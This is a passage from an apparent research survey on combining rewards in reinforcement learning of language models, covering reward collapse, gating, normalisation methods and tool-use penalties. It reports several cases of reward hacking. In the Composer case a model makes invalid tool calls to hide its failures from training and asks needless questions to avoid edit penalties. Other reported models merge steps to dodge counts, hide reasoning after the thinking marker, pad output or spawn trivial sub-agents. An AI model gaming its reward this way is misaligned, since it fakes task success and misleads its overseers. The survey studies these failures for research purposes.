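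The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. One setting gave an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The other gave it for a negative final answer, which is correct on only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct, for Qwen3-4B on 1,498 held-out problems.

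| Training reward | pass@4, brevity | Mean length in tokens | pass@4, negative answers | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Credit only for earning both | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian method | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
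| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The untrained model scored poorly partly because of the token limit. Its answers averaged 497 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before finishing, which explains how a model that guesses in nine tokens could beat it. With the equal sum, a single attempt was correct 20.7% of the time and at least one of four attempts was correct 22.0% of the time, so the model was giving nearly the same guess on every attempt.

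Reweighting worked for negative answers on Qwen3-4B, where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 brought pass@4 close to the level for correctness alone. The same weights failed for brevity on that model. On Qwen3-1.7B, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. The larger model solves more problems, so it should produce fewer groups with no correct answer. This fits the explanation based on group normalisation, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

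Rewarding only answers that were both correct and brief also failed, even though brief wrong answers earned nothing. Long correct solutions earned nothing either, so short guesses that were occasionally right earned more on average. A rule that reserves a bonus for correct answers therefore still has to reward correct answers that don't qualify for the bonus.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the auxiliary weight during training until at least half the answers earn the auxiliary reward. Once most answers were brief, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, leaving only the reward for correctness. But the model kept writing nine-token guesses, probably because it had stopped producing the longer solutions it could have learned from. If so, removing a harmful bonus after a collapse may be too late to reverse it.

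Gating with brevity cut the average length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but it also lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.3% to 43.8%. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, below the 31.0% reached by training on correctness alone.

### Fast programs and other models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems, where correctness meant passing every test. One auxiliary reward went to programs that finished in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other went to programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did on the held-out problems.

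| Training reward (Qwen3-4B) | pass@4, under 60 ms | Mean running time | pass@4, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.459 | 383 ms | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.108 |
| Gated reward | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.585 |

In the examples, models trained on the sum wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. The gated reward preserved accuracy and made programs about 11% faster. In one example, the model trained on the gated reward replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass over the data.

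The negative-answer results also held for two Llama models. On Llama-3.2-3B, pass@4 was 0.939 with correctness alone, 0.081 with the two rewards summed and 0.935 with gating. The brevity results were more mixed. Correctness alone reached 76.6% accuracy on both Llama models, gating reached 65.7% and 62.7%, and the Lagrangian method stayed above 60% on both. Several other methods still reached between 55% and 62% because the models learned to reason within the token limit instead of guessing. Gating clearly helped when the easy reward conflicted with correctness, but it had only a small advantage when the model could earn both.

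With the negative-answer bonus, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. A short trial run could therefore have made the combined reward look safe.

### A search bonus that depends on the answer

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, used gating to encourage a search agent to keep looking. Their 9-billion-parameter model could search the web, read pages and PDF files, and run Python. Search engines may miss a page because of a small difference in wording, so the designers wanted the model to try several queries. The bonus is

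R_effort = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × R_acc

where R_acc is 0.9 times a grade from a language-model judge, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A fully correct answer after 20 calls earns 0.90 plus a bonus of 0.09. A wrong answer earns no bonus however many calls the model makes, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls.

The bonus is too small for an answer to outscore one with a better grade. An answer graded 0.75 earns 0.78 with the full bonus, while a perfect answer without tools earns 0.90. But the training algorithm normalises rewards within groups of 16 runs, much as GRPO does. If all 16 answers are perfect and well formed, their advantages depend only on the number of tool calls, so training pushes the model to search more on questions it already answers correctly. The gate, which prevents such updates when every answer is wrong, doesn't prevent them in this case.

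The trained model's accuracy on XBench, a test of web research, rose from 51.1% to 59.8%. Nong and colleagues varied the amount of context and whether old search results were removed, but they kept the bonus in every version, so the gate's contribution is unknown. With old results removed, the model averaged 54.9 calls per question, about 25 more than the bonus directly rewards.

### Normalising each reward separately

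Another approach is to normalise each reward before adding them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed

A = Σₖ (Rₖ − group mean of Rₖ) / (group standard deviation of Rₖ)

They prove that, when rewards are uncorrelated, GRPO's advantage correlates with each reward in proportion to that reward's standard deviation, so rewards that vary more dominate the advantage. Under their own formula, with very large groups, each of K uncorrelated rewards has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K.

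In one test, a Llama model learned to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO optimised readability to the point that 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Normalising the two rewards separately reduced this to 5.6%. A large penalty for output in the wrong language worked better, reducing it to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with separate normalisation.

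In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although earning both rewards should count for more than earning one. Their method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and normalises the sum across the batch. On tool-calling tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs.

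Liu and colleagues also combined their method with a gate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with a bonus for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, only correct answers received the bonus. The results below are for AIME, a small set of difficult competition problems.

| Length bonus | Normalisation | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
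| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ungated | Total reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Ungated | Each reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated | Total reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated | Each reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate and separate normalisation each recovered about 3 points, but only the two together beat the untrained model. Differences on the other four mathematics tests were smaller. Lowering the weight of the ungated bonus to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. With the gate, that number rose steadily as the weight fell.

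Separate normalisation collapsed in all of Li and colleagues' Qwen mathematics and programming settings, which suggests that it is not a complete remedy. Their theorem does not cover this method, but in their calculations it can settle on either guessing or working the problem out when η is above a threshold, depending on the starting policy.

Separate normalisation also erases any weight the designer applies beforehand. If one output in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its normalised penalty is −3.9 whether the original deduction was 0.02 or 1. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is unsuitable when some objectives matter more than others. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the weights after normalising each reward. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the brief wrong answer to the harder question would have an advantage of 0.17 before the final batch step instead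 of 1.73. Li and colleagues tested only equal weights, so the collapses they observed do not show that weighting after normalisation would fail.

Two other reports give weaker evidence against separate normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four runs that used it, none of which beat a simpler method with gating. One ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the idea itself did not cause all the failures. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned rewards for predictions during a task. It also found that separate normalisation underperformed, but tested it in only two runs. It recommends subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

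Removing the division preserves the designer's weights, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model trained without it had 0% correct formatting. The format signal may have been too weak, because the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Li and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO collapsed on both Qwen models, but again they tested it only with equal weights. Their analysis suggests that a small auxiliary weight should be safer without the division, but they did not train a model that way.

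### From one model to a pipeline

Li and colleagues trained a single model in each run, with artificial auxiliary rewards that were easy to earn. Their theory covers two rewards that are each 0 or 1, while a pipeline such as MMOA-RAG has a graded F1 score and several components that affect it. The experiments show that a sum of rewards can fail badly, but they don't measure how often this happens in pipelines.

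For an easily earned term to pull training away from the task, the behaviour it rewards must compete with the task. A reward for brevity competes with solving a mathematics problem that needs a long solution, but MMOA-RAG's selector can choose good documents and list them correctly at the same time. Its penalty for incorrect lists is equivalent to a bonus for correct ones. That bonus is easy to earn and as large as the maximum F1, but the selector can earn it without choosing worse documents. Chen and colleagues also report that the penalties are zero for most outputs, which limits their influence.

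Limits on searches are more likely to compete with the task. JADE's sudden switch to one search per question resembles the collapse to nine-token answers, but its experiments do not show that the cause was the same.

Whether a small weight keeps a penalty small depends on the training algorithm. MMOA-RAG uses MAPPO, where a learned critic provides the baseline, and its advantage formula does not divide by a group's standard deviation. A small penalty therefore stays small even when every answer is wrong. The comparison of expected rewards still applies, since the theorem also holds for exact policy gradient, so a learned baseline does not make a bad set of weights safe.

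A planner trained with GRPO would be more exposed. Suppose it attempts a question four times, making one, two, three and three searches, and the pipeline scores an F1 of 0 each time. With a penalty proportional to the number of searches, the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, however small the penalty is. Training would favour fewer searches on a question where the pipeline may have needed more. Partial credit from F1 makes groups with identical scores less common, although small differences in F1 can also be noise.

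MMOA-RAG also has a KL penalty, which most of the runs by Li and colleagues lacked. In their mathematics experiments, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a weight of 1 almost stopped learning. MMOA-RAG's weights lie between these values but are not directly comparable, because it applies the penalty to the reward instead of the loss.

Gating could also work in a pipeline. For example, the selector could receive the full F1 for a valid list and half of it for an invalid one. But when the generator failed, both rewards would be zero and the selector would learn nothing about format. Sun and Kazakov's Freebase model stopped following its output format under a reward with a similar gap.

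It therefore makes sense to gate rewards for optional behaviour, such as brevity or extra searches, and to leave penalties for unreadable output ungated. Nong and colleagues follow this pattern, deducting separately for malformed and repetitive output whatever the quality of the answer. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for an agent that plans and runs several tool calls at once. It gates the planning reward by the final outcome, leaves the format reward ungated, and normalises each reward separately, with the largest weight on the outcome.

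## How models satisfy a penalty without doing what it was meant to secure

In the collapses described above, models gave up correct answers for an easier reward, but a penalty can also fail while the answers stay correct. A rule-based penalty depends on something a program can measure, such as the number of lines or tokens, so outputs with the same measurement lose the same amount. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking partly to this kind of compression, in which behaviours that the designer would judge very differently can receive the same simple score. If a model can lower the measurement more easily than it can improve its behaviour, training will tend to favour the easier change.

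### Avoiding evaluation

A model can escape a penalty by producing output that the training program never scores. This happened with Composer, the coding model made by Cursor, which develops an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on live use. Cursor serves a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

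Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded the examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Training can make an output more probable even when it discards examples of that output. A discarded example adds nothing to the update, just as if its advantage were zero. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the baseline is zero. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a genuine attempt has an average advantage of −0.6, so training makes attempts less probable. Broken calls then become more probable, because the probabilities must add up to 1. On a task with an 80% success rate, the average advantage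 is +0.6 and broken calls become rarer. The selective pattern can therefore arise without the model planning it. It would disappear if the baseline were the average reward of the scored attempts at the same task, since attempts would then have an average advantage of zero. Jackson and colleagues do not say which baseline they used.

A retrieval pipeline would have the same gap if it dropped malformed document lists from its training data. MMOA-RAG avoids this by scoring such lists and deducting 1 from the reward.

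Composer also learned to avoid penalties for bad edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it began to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Editing rates fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise them, but Jackson and colleagues do not specify the change.

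If a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns -1 and a question earns 0, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only when the chance of a good edit is above 50%. Composer would then ask a question about a difficult request even if the request was clear. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower the threshold to 40%, but it would also discourage questions about ambiguous requests. ParaVT's model may have stopped calling tools for a similar reason, to avoid a risky action.

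Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to hide in live use than in simulation because dissatisfied users expose them. That is plausible, but the reward already drew on user responses and still permitted both behaviours. They also report no controlled comparison of training with and without either fix.

Penalizing an invalid tool call may not be enough in a long run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one such call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, it then trains the model to match, without seeing the hint, the token probabilities it produces with the hint.

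### Changing the counted unit

A limit on the number of items depends on what the program counts as one item. Suppose a rewriter must put each sub-question on its own line and the program counts lines. For the Vermont question, the rewriter could ask on one line which conference the team plays in and what that conference was called from 1988 to 1996, and the program would count one sub-question. A rewriter with five things to look up could likewise fit them into four lines and avoid MMOA-RAG's deduction of 0.5. This would raise its expected reward whenever combining the questions lowered expected F1 by less than 0.5.

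This example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published measurement of packed queries in a jointly trained pipeline. Whether packing evades the limit depends on the limit's purpose. A packed line uses one search instead of two, but the retriever has to match one query to two needs and may find documents for only one.

Some designers want a form of packing. *ParallelSearch* (2025) penalises many search actions on questions that split into independent parts, which encourages the model to send several sub-queries in one action. This saves time because the searches run in parallel, but it would not save money if the search provider charged for each query.

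*SE-Search* (2026) uses a stricter count, which includes only "atomic" queries that stay within a length limit and differ from each other. If N is the number of valid queries and T the maximum number of search turns, the query term is −max(1, N) for a correct answer and min(T, N) for a wrong one. The diversity rule stops a model from increasing the reward for a wrong answer by repeating one query. Packing could still reduce the penalty on a correct answer if the program leaves overlong queries out of N. The term's weight also has to stay small, because the term alone gives wrong answers with many searches a higher reward than correct ones.

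The closest measured case of packing comes from mathematics. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, wanted reasoning models to take fewer steps, and they counted each paragraph as a step. For each question, they sampled four answers and found S*, the smallest number of paragraphs in any correct one. An answer with S paragraphs then received

R = correctness − β · max(0, S − S*)

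where correctness is 1 or 0. They skipped the update if all four answers were wrong. With their usual β of 0.01, an answer with 20 paragraphs more than the shortest correct one loses 0.2.

At first, the number of paragraphs fell, their length grew slightly, and the answers became shorter overall. Later, the model began to merge several steps into one paragraph, so paragraphs grew much longer while the total length stopped falling. Wu and colleagues responded by ending training at that point, which avoids the later phase but leaves the incentive to merge steps.

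With a heavier penalty (β = 0.1), the model merged its steps early in training instead of removing redundant ones, and its final answers were longer than with β between 0.0001 and 0.01. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed high throughout, so a designer who tracked only accuracy and the number of paragraphs would have missed the problem.

To justify using paragraphs to measure steps, Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.661 between the number of paragraphs in each of 2,000 answers and the number of steps that another model, Gemini 2.5, counted there. This is weaker support than it looks, because their prompt told Gemini where paragraphs end and asked it to count even short ones, which may have raised the correlation. The answers also came from the model before training, when it had no incentive to merge steps.

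Counting tokens makes this kind of repackaging pointless, because merging two paragraphs removes almost no tokens. But a model can still lower its token count by leaving out reasoning it needs. The table shows results on MATH500 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 4,053 |
| GRPO without a step penalty | 93.0% | 3,009 |
| Penalty per paragraph, stopped early | 92.0% | 1,353 |
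| Penalty per token | 64.2% | 598 |
| Both penalties | 72.0% | 502 |

The paragraph penalty worked well until merging became prevalent. Length fell by about a quarter even without the penalty, so the penalty does not account for the whole reduction.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a more extreme case of merging, in which a model earned a reward for each reasoning step. The baseline deducted more from responses with more steps, even when their total rewards were equal. The model ended up writing a single, extremely long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately. As in ReMA, the penalty was implicit in the training calculation.

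A bonus for each item has the opposite effect. In *Break the Block* (2026), a model marks where each block of its reasoning begins or ends and earns a reward that depends on the blocks. With a suitable cap on the markers, each block held one meaningful step, such as calculating a profit, but with a very high cap or none, the model inserted extra markers in the middle of a single calculation. Jackson and colleagues mention a similar trick in programming, where a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a complexity metric, though they give no data on how often this occurs.

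Wu and colleagues could see the merging because they tracked both the number and the length of the paragraphs. The same check would work for a rewriter. If the average sub-question grows from 10 words to 20 while the number of sub-questions falls from four to two, the rewriter is probably merging them.

### Moving reasoning out of the measured part

A hybrid reasoning model can write its reasoning in a marked thinking section before it answers, or leave that section empty and answer directly. Direct answers usually take less compute, so some designers reward them more highly. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one such reward, taken from an earlier system called AutoThink.

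| Thinking section | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 2 | −1 |

The program treats a response as a direct answer if it starts with the marker that closes the thinking section. The model can still reason at length after that marker. If reasoning makes the answer correct 90% of the time, the model's average reward is 0.9 when it reasons in the thinking section and 1.7 when it does the same reasoning after the marker.

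AutoThink's first training stage produced this behaviour. On the 30 problems of AIME24, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers with a thinking section. The gap was wider across five mathematics tests, where the averages were 5,876 and 9,712 tokens. In one example, an AutoThink model closed the thinking section immediately, reasoned with phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", closed the section a second time and gave the correct answer.

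Gan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with the same reward and once with their own version, which adds a cap on the length of direct answers. They measured how often the direct answers contained words typical of thinking.

| Training step | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

A test at step 100 would have missed most of the problem. The words are a crude sign of reasoning, since a model could reason without them, but direct answers in the training data also became much longer without the cap.

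Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit on direct answers for each question. When a model uses the thinking section, it normally writes out a clean solution afterwards, and the limit is twice the average length of these solutions among the sampled responses to that question. If no sampled response used the thinking section, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A direct answer over the limit earns −2, even if it is correct. Padding the solution in one response raises the limit for other responses but earns that response nothing extra, so the model has little direct incentive to raise the limit.

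An earlier system, AdaptThink, used one limit for all questions. A single limit works poorly because a direct answer to a hard problem can be longer than a full chain of reasoning about an easy one. AdaptThink's direct answers averaged 2,281 to 4,103 tokens, depending on its settings, compared with 837 under the variable cap.

Across the five tests, the new method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0% and cut the average response from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Most of that saving came from much shorter thinking responses, since direct answers made up only 0.8% to 29.4% of responses, depending on the test.

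Reasoning can move into direct answers even when the reward contains no bonus for answering directly. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) examined models further trained only in direct-answer mode. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations when it thinks and when it answers directly, and added it to the activations of a model without this further training as it answered directly. This reproduced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain from the best training run.

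Liu and Honavar also reversed the shift that training had caused along this direction in fifteen trained versions. In the nine that had both improved and moved towards thinking, the reversal removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain, so this range does not describe all training of this kind. The reversal also made the models repeat themselves more, which could itself lower accuracy. But shifting the activations in a random direction had almost no effect. In two versions that had moved away from thinking and lost accuracy, the reversal raised accuracy, which general damage would not explain. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with interventions on weights, activations and attention heads.

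According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer began leaving long chains of thought in code comments during training. Cursor watches for such behaviour and occasionally adds rewards to correct it. The report does not link the comments to a length penalty, so they may have had another cause.

Cursor's own length penalty covers almost everything the model does. Its input x is a weighted total of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. The deduction is

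C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of x cost 2 in total, and it takes five more units to add another 2. Extra work therefore costs more on a short task than on a long one. A comment in an edited file presumably counts as tool-call tokens, so moving reasoning there would still cost something. It could still save reward if those tokens had a lower weight than thinking tokens.

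In a pipeline, one component could also do part of another's reasoning. If only the generator has a length limit and it can read the rewriter's sub-questions, the rewriter could work out part of the answer in them without being penalised. Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on such shortcuts can lead models to misbehave more widely, including by concealing their intent.

### Padding and repetition

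Some designers reward long answers because hard problems often need extended reasoning, but a model can then add text that doesn't help solve the problem. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that penalised short wrong answers more than long wrong ones. After enough training, the model made its answers to hard questions longer by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The incentive to lengthen answers was strongest when accuracy was low, because most answers were then wrong and the reward favoured longer wrong answers.

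The remedy was a penalty for repeated sequences of words. In two runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with the penalty and one without, the penalty shortened the reasoning and improved test results. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole output, presumably because this made it easier for the model to learn what to avoid.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports the same fault and a similar penalty, based on three-word sequences. The phrase "check the answer again check the answer again" contains six such sequences, and two of them, or a third, are repeats. A program can easily calculate this fraction, but it would find no repetition if the second half read "verify this result once more".

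*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence of a model's reasoning for being faithful to a source text, and the model learned to pad its reasoning with correct sentences that restated earlier points. The paper added a penalty that compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one, using a model that represents meaning as numbers. Comparing it with every similar earlier sentence would have repeatedly penalised useful steps in a long argument about one subject.

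Another defence is to cap the reward. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded reasoning actions, identified partly by keywords, but stopped counting at 20 so that the model would not learn just to produce the keywords. A cap limits the reward from padding, but the model can still pad up to that limit.

A reward that could be earned by padding does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a 3-point bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of whether the answer was correct. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the trained model wrote an average of 6.13 lines, about twice the required number. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 compared with 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63%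 compared with 51%). This is evidence against padding with empty lines. But the bonus does not grow after the third line, so the model had no reason to pad an answer that already had three.

### Kimi K2.5's bonus for parallel work

A term that corrects one fault can create another. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, includes an orchestrator that can divide a task among sub-agents working at the same time. Reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the reward as

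r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the result of the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

The first bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether sub-agents would help. But it also rewards starting many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. They added the second bonus to prevent this.

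To see what the second bonus can and cannot do, suppose that r_parallel is a tenth of the number of sub-agents, both weights are 0.1, and every approach gets the same task score.

| What the orchestrator does | Parallel bonus | Finish bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets three useful subtasks, all finished | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Sets ten vague subtasks, none finished | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
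| Sets ten trivial subtasks, all finished | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the first bonus alone, ten vague subtasks earn more than three useful ones. Adding the second bonus reverses that order, but ten trivial subtasks then earn the most. Rewarding completion discourages subtasks that cannot be finished, but it doesn't discourage unnecessary ones.

The Kimi Team also limit critical steps, which they count at each stage of a task by adding the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take ten each, the stage counts as 11 critical steps instead of 31, so dividing the work well helps the orchestrator stay within the limit. However, a needless fourth sub-agent that took two steps would leave the count at 11, so this limit does not penalise quick padding either.

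The final safeguard is to reduce both weights to zero during training. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as staged shaping, which encourages parallel work early and shifts emphasis to task success later. Once the weights reach zero, none of the four approaches in the table earns a bonus, so the orchestrator gains nothing by creating trivial subtasks, or by dropping them if they don't harm the result. As in the brevity experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, removing a bonus may not undo what the model learned from it.

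During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad search tasks, the system with sub-agents had an F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures support the use of sub-agents, but they do not isolate the effect of either bonus or of the annealing.

The description of the reward gives no values for the two weights. Zhang notes that the public report also omits the annealing schedule and gives too little detail about the optimiser, data or ablations for others to reproduce the training. Zhang interprets r_parallel as a reward for genuine speed-up, whereas the Kimi Team describe it as a reward for creating sub-agents. Under Zhang's interpretation, needless sub-agents would earn nothing. Among the 84 works surveyed, Zhang found no principled method for deciding when and how fast to remove such a bonus.

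## When a penalty suppresses useful work

A penalty can also do harm by reducing the behaviour it targets. If the model skips searches that would have led to correct answers, it makes fewer calls but gives worse answers. The damage depends on how much the penalised work helps, which varies between questions and usually increases as the model becomes more skilled.

### Five rewards for one search agent

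In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images. The model could search by text, search by image or answer directly. They used GRPO and the same training data throughout and changed only the reward.

One version of the reward copied the penalty from an earlier system, MMSearch-R1. This version gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for valid formatting, and multiplied the answer score by 0.9 if the model had used any tool. A second version dropped the multiplier. A third gave 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.1 for formatting and 0.2 for using a tool, whether or not the question required one.

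Yan and colleagues' own reward gives that 0.2 only when the model's choice to search or answer directly matches a label. To make the labels, they had the untrained model attempt each question eight times without tools, and if all eight attempts failed, they marked the question as needing a search. About 34% of the questions were not marked, and on those the model earns the 0.2 by answering directly.

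The table gives averages over five test sets, along with accuracy on one of them, MMSearch.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Questions with a tool call | Accuracy on MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.0% | 81.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.9 multiplier for using a tool | 47.7% | 81.9% | 48.2% |
| Answer and format only | 52.6% | 99.8% | 58.5% |
| Bonus for any tool call | 48.8% | 99.6% | 46.8% |
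| Bonus for matching the label | 52.8% | 88.8% | 55.2% |

Yan and colleagues call the model trained with the multiplier "tool-shy". The term is relative, since the model still used a tool on 63% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. It was about five points less accurate than the model trained without the multiplier, and skipped searches may not explain all of that loss. On MMSearch, it used a tool on 91.2% of questions, 5.5 percentage points less than the model trained with labels, yet its accuracy was 7 points lower. It may also have searched on the wrong questions or made poorer use of the results.

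Rewarding only the answer and format led the model to search on nearly every question. Its accuracy was almost the same as with the labels, so the labels' main benefit was fewer searches.

The bonus for any tool call also raised the search rate to about 100%, but accuracy fell. Yan and colleagues describe this as a collapse caused by reward hacking. The drop was about four points on average and larger on MMSearch, which has only 171 questions. Too much searching cannot explain the drop, because the model trained on answers and format searched just as often and was more accurate. Once every run in a GRPO group uses a tool, they all get the same bonus and it no longer affects the advantages, so the harm must have come from earlier in training or from chance.

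The result from a fifth reward is a reason to be cautious about all these gaps. This reward raised the label bonus's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered the answer's weight from 0.7 to 0.6. Average accuracy fell from 52.8% to 49.5%, although the model searched about as often as before.

Yan and colleagues argue that the multiplier is contradictory because it reduces the reward for searching even when a question requires a search. But if the model cannot answer without searching, a successful search still earns more than a direct answer (0.91 versus 0.1 for format alone). The multiplier makes a direct answer the better choice only when guesses often succeed. If a direct answer is right 60% of the time, a search must be right more than 67% of the time to earn more.

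### The condition for tool collapse

In *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked out when a penalty for using tools makes every tool a worse choice than answering directly. Their system, ActiveForager, answers questions about live video. It receives the four most recent frames at low resolution and can answer at once, zoom in, recall an earlier event or wait for more frames.

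A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses η. Using a tool costs λC, where C is the amount of visual data on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the price. If a direct answer is correct with probability p₀ and an answer after using a tool is correct with probability p, the expected rewards are

direct answer: p₀ − η(1 − p₀)

answer after a tool: p − η(1 − p) − λC

The tool earns less whenever

p − p₀ < λC / (1 + η)

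If the most helpful tool improves accuracy by less than this threshold, calculated using the cheapest tool's cost, every tool has a lower expected reward than a direct answer. Li, Gao and colleagues prove that direct answers then have a positive average advantage and tool calls a negative one, so training makes tool calls rarer. A penalty of η for wrong answers lowers the threshold, because correcting a wrong answer with a tool then raises the reward by 1 + η instead of 1.

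With the paper's settings, λ = 0.03 and η = 0.5, the threshold is at most 0.02, so a tool that raises accuracy by more than two percentage points is still worth using. The penalty is therefore much milder than the theorem might suggest.

The main experiment compares training with and without a separate utility reward. This reward measures how much a tool's evidence raises the probability a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. It counts only if the final answer is correct and the model's stated reason fits the tool it chose.

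| Model and training | Questions where the model zoomed in | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without utility reward | 0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with utility reward | 12.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without utility reward | 15.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with utility reward | 25.8% | 67.9% |

Every run used the same penalty on tool use, so the experiment shows the value of the utility reward but not the harm done by the penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model zoomed in for only 0.06% of questions before training, so the penalty had almost no zooming to suppress. The larger model is better evidence of suppression, because it zoomed in for 25.6% of questions before training. Without the utility reward, reinforcement learning left both models less accurate than supervised training alone did (59.1% and 64.1%). A run without the penalty (λ = 0) would show how much of this drop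 the penalty caused.

### Penalising a skill before the model has learned it

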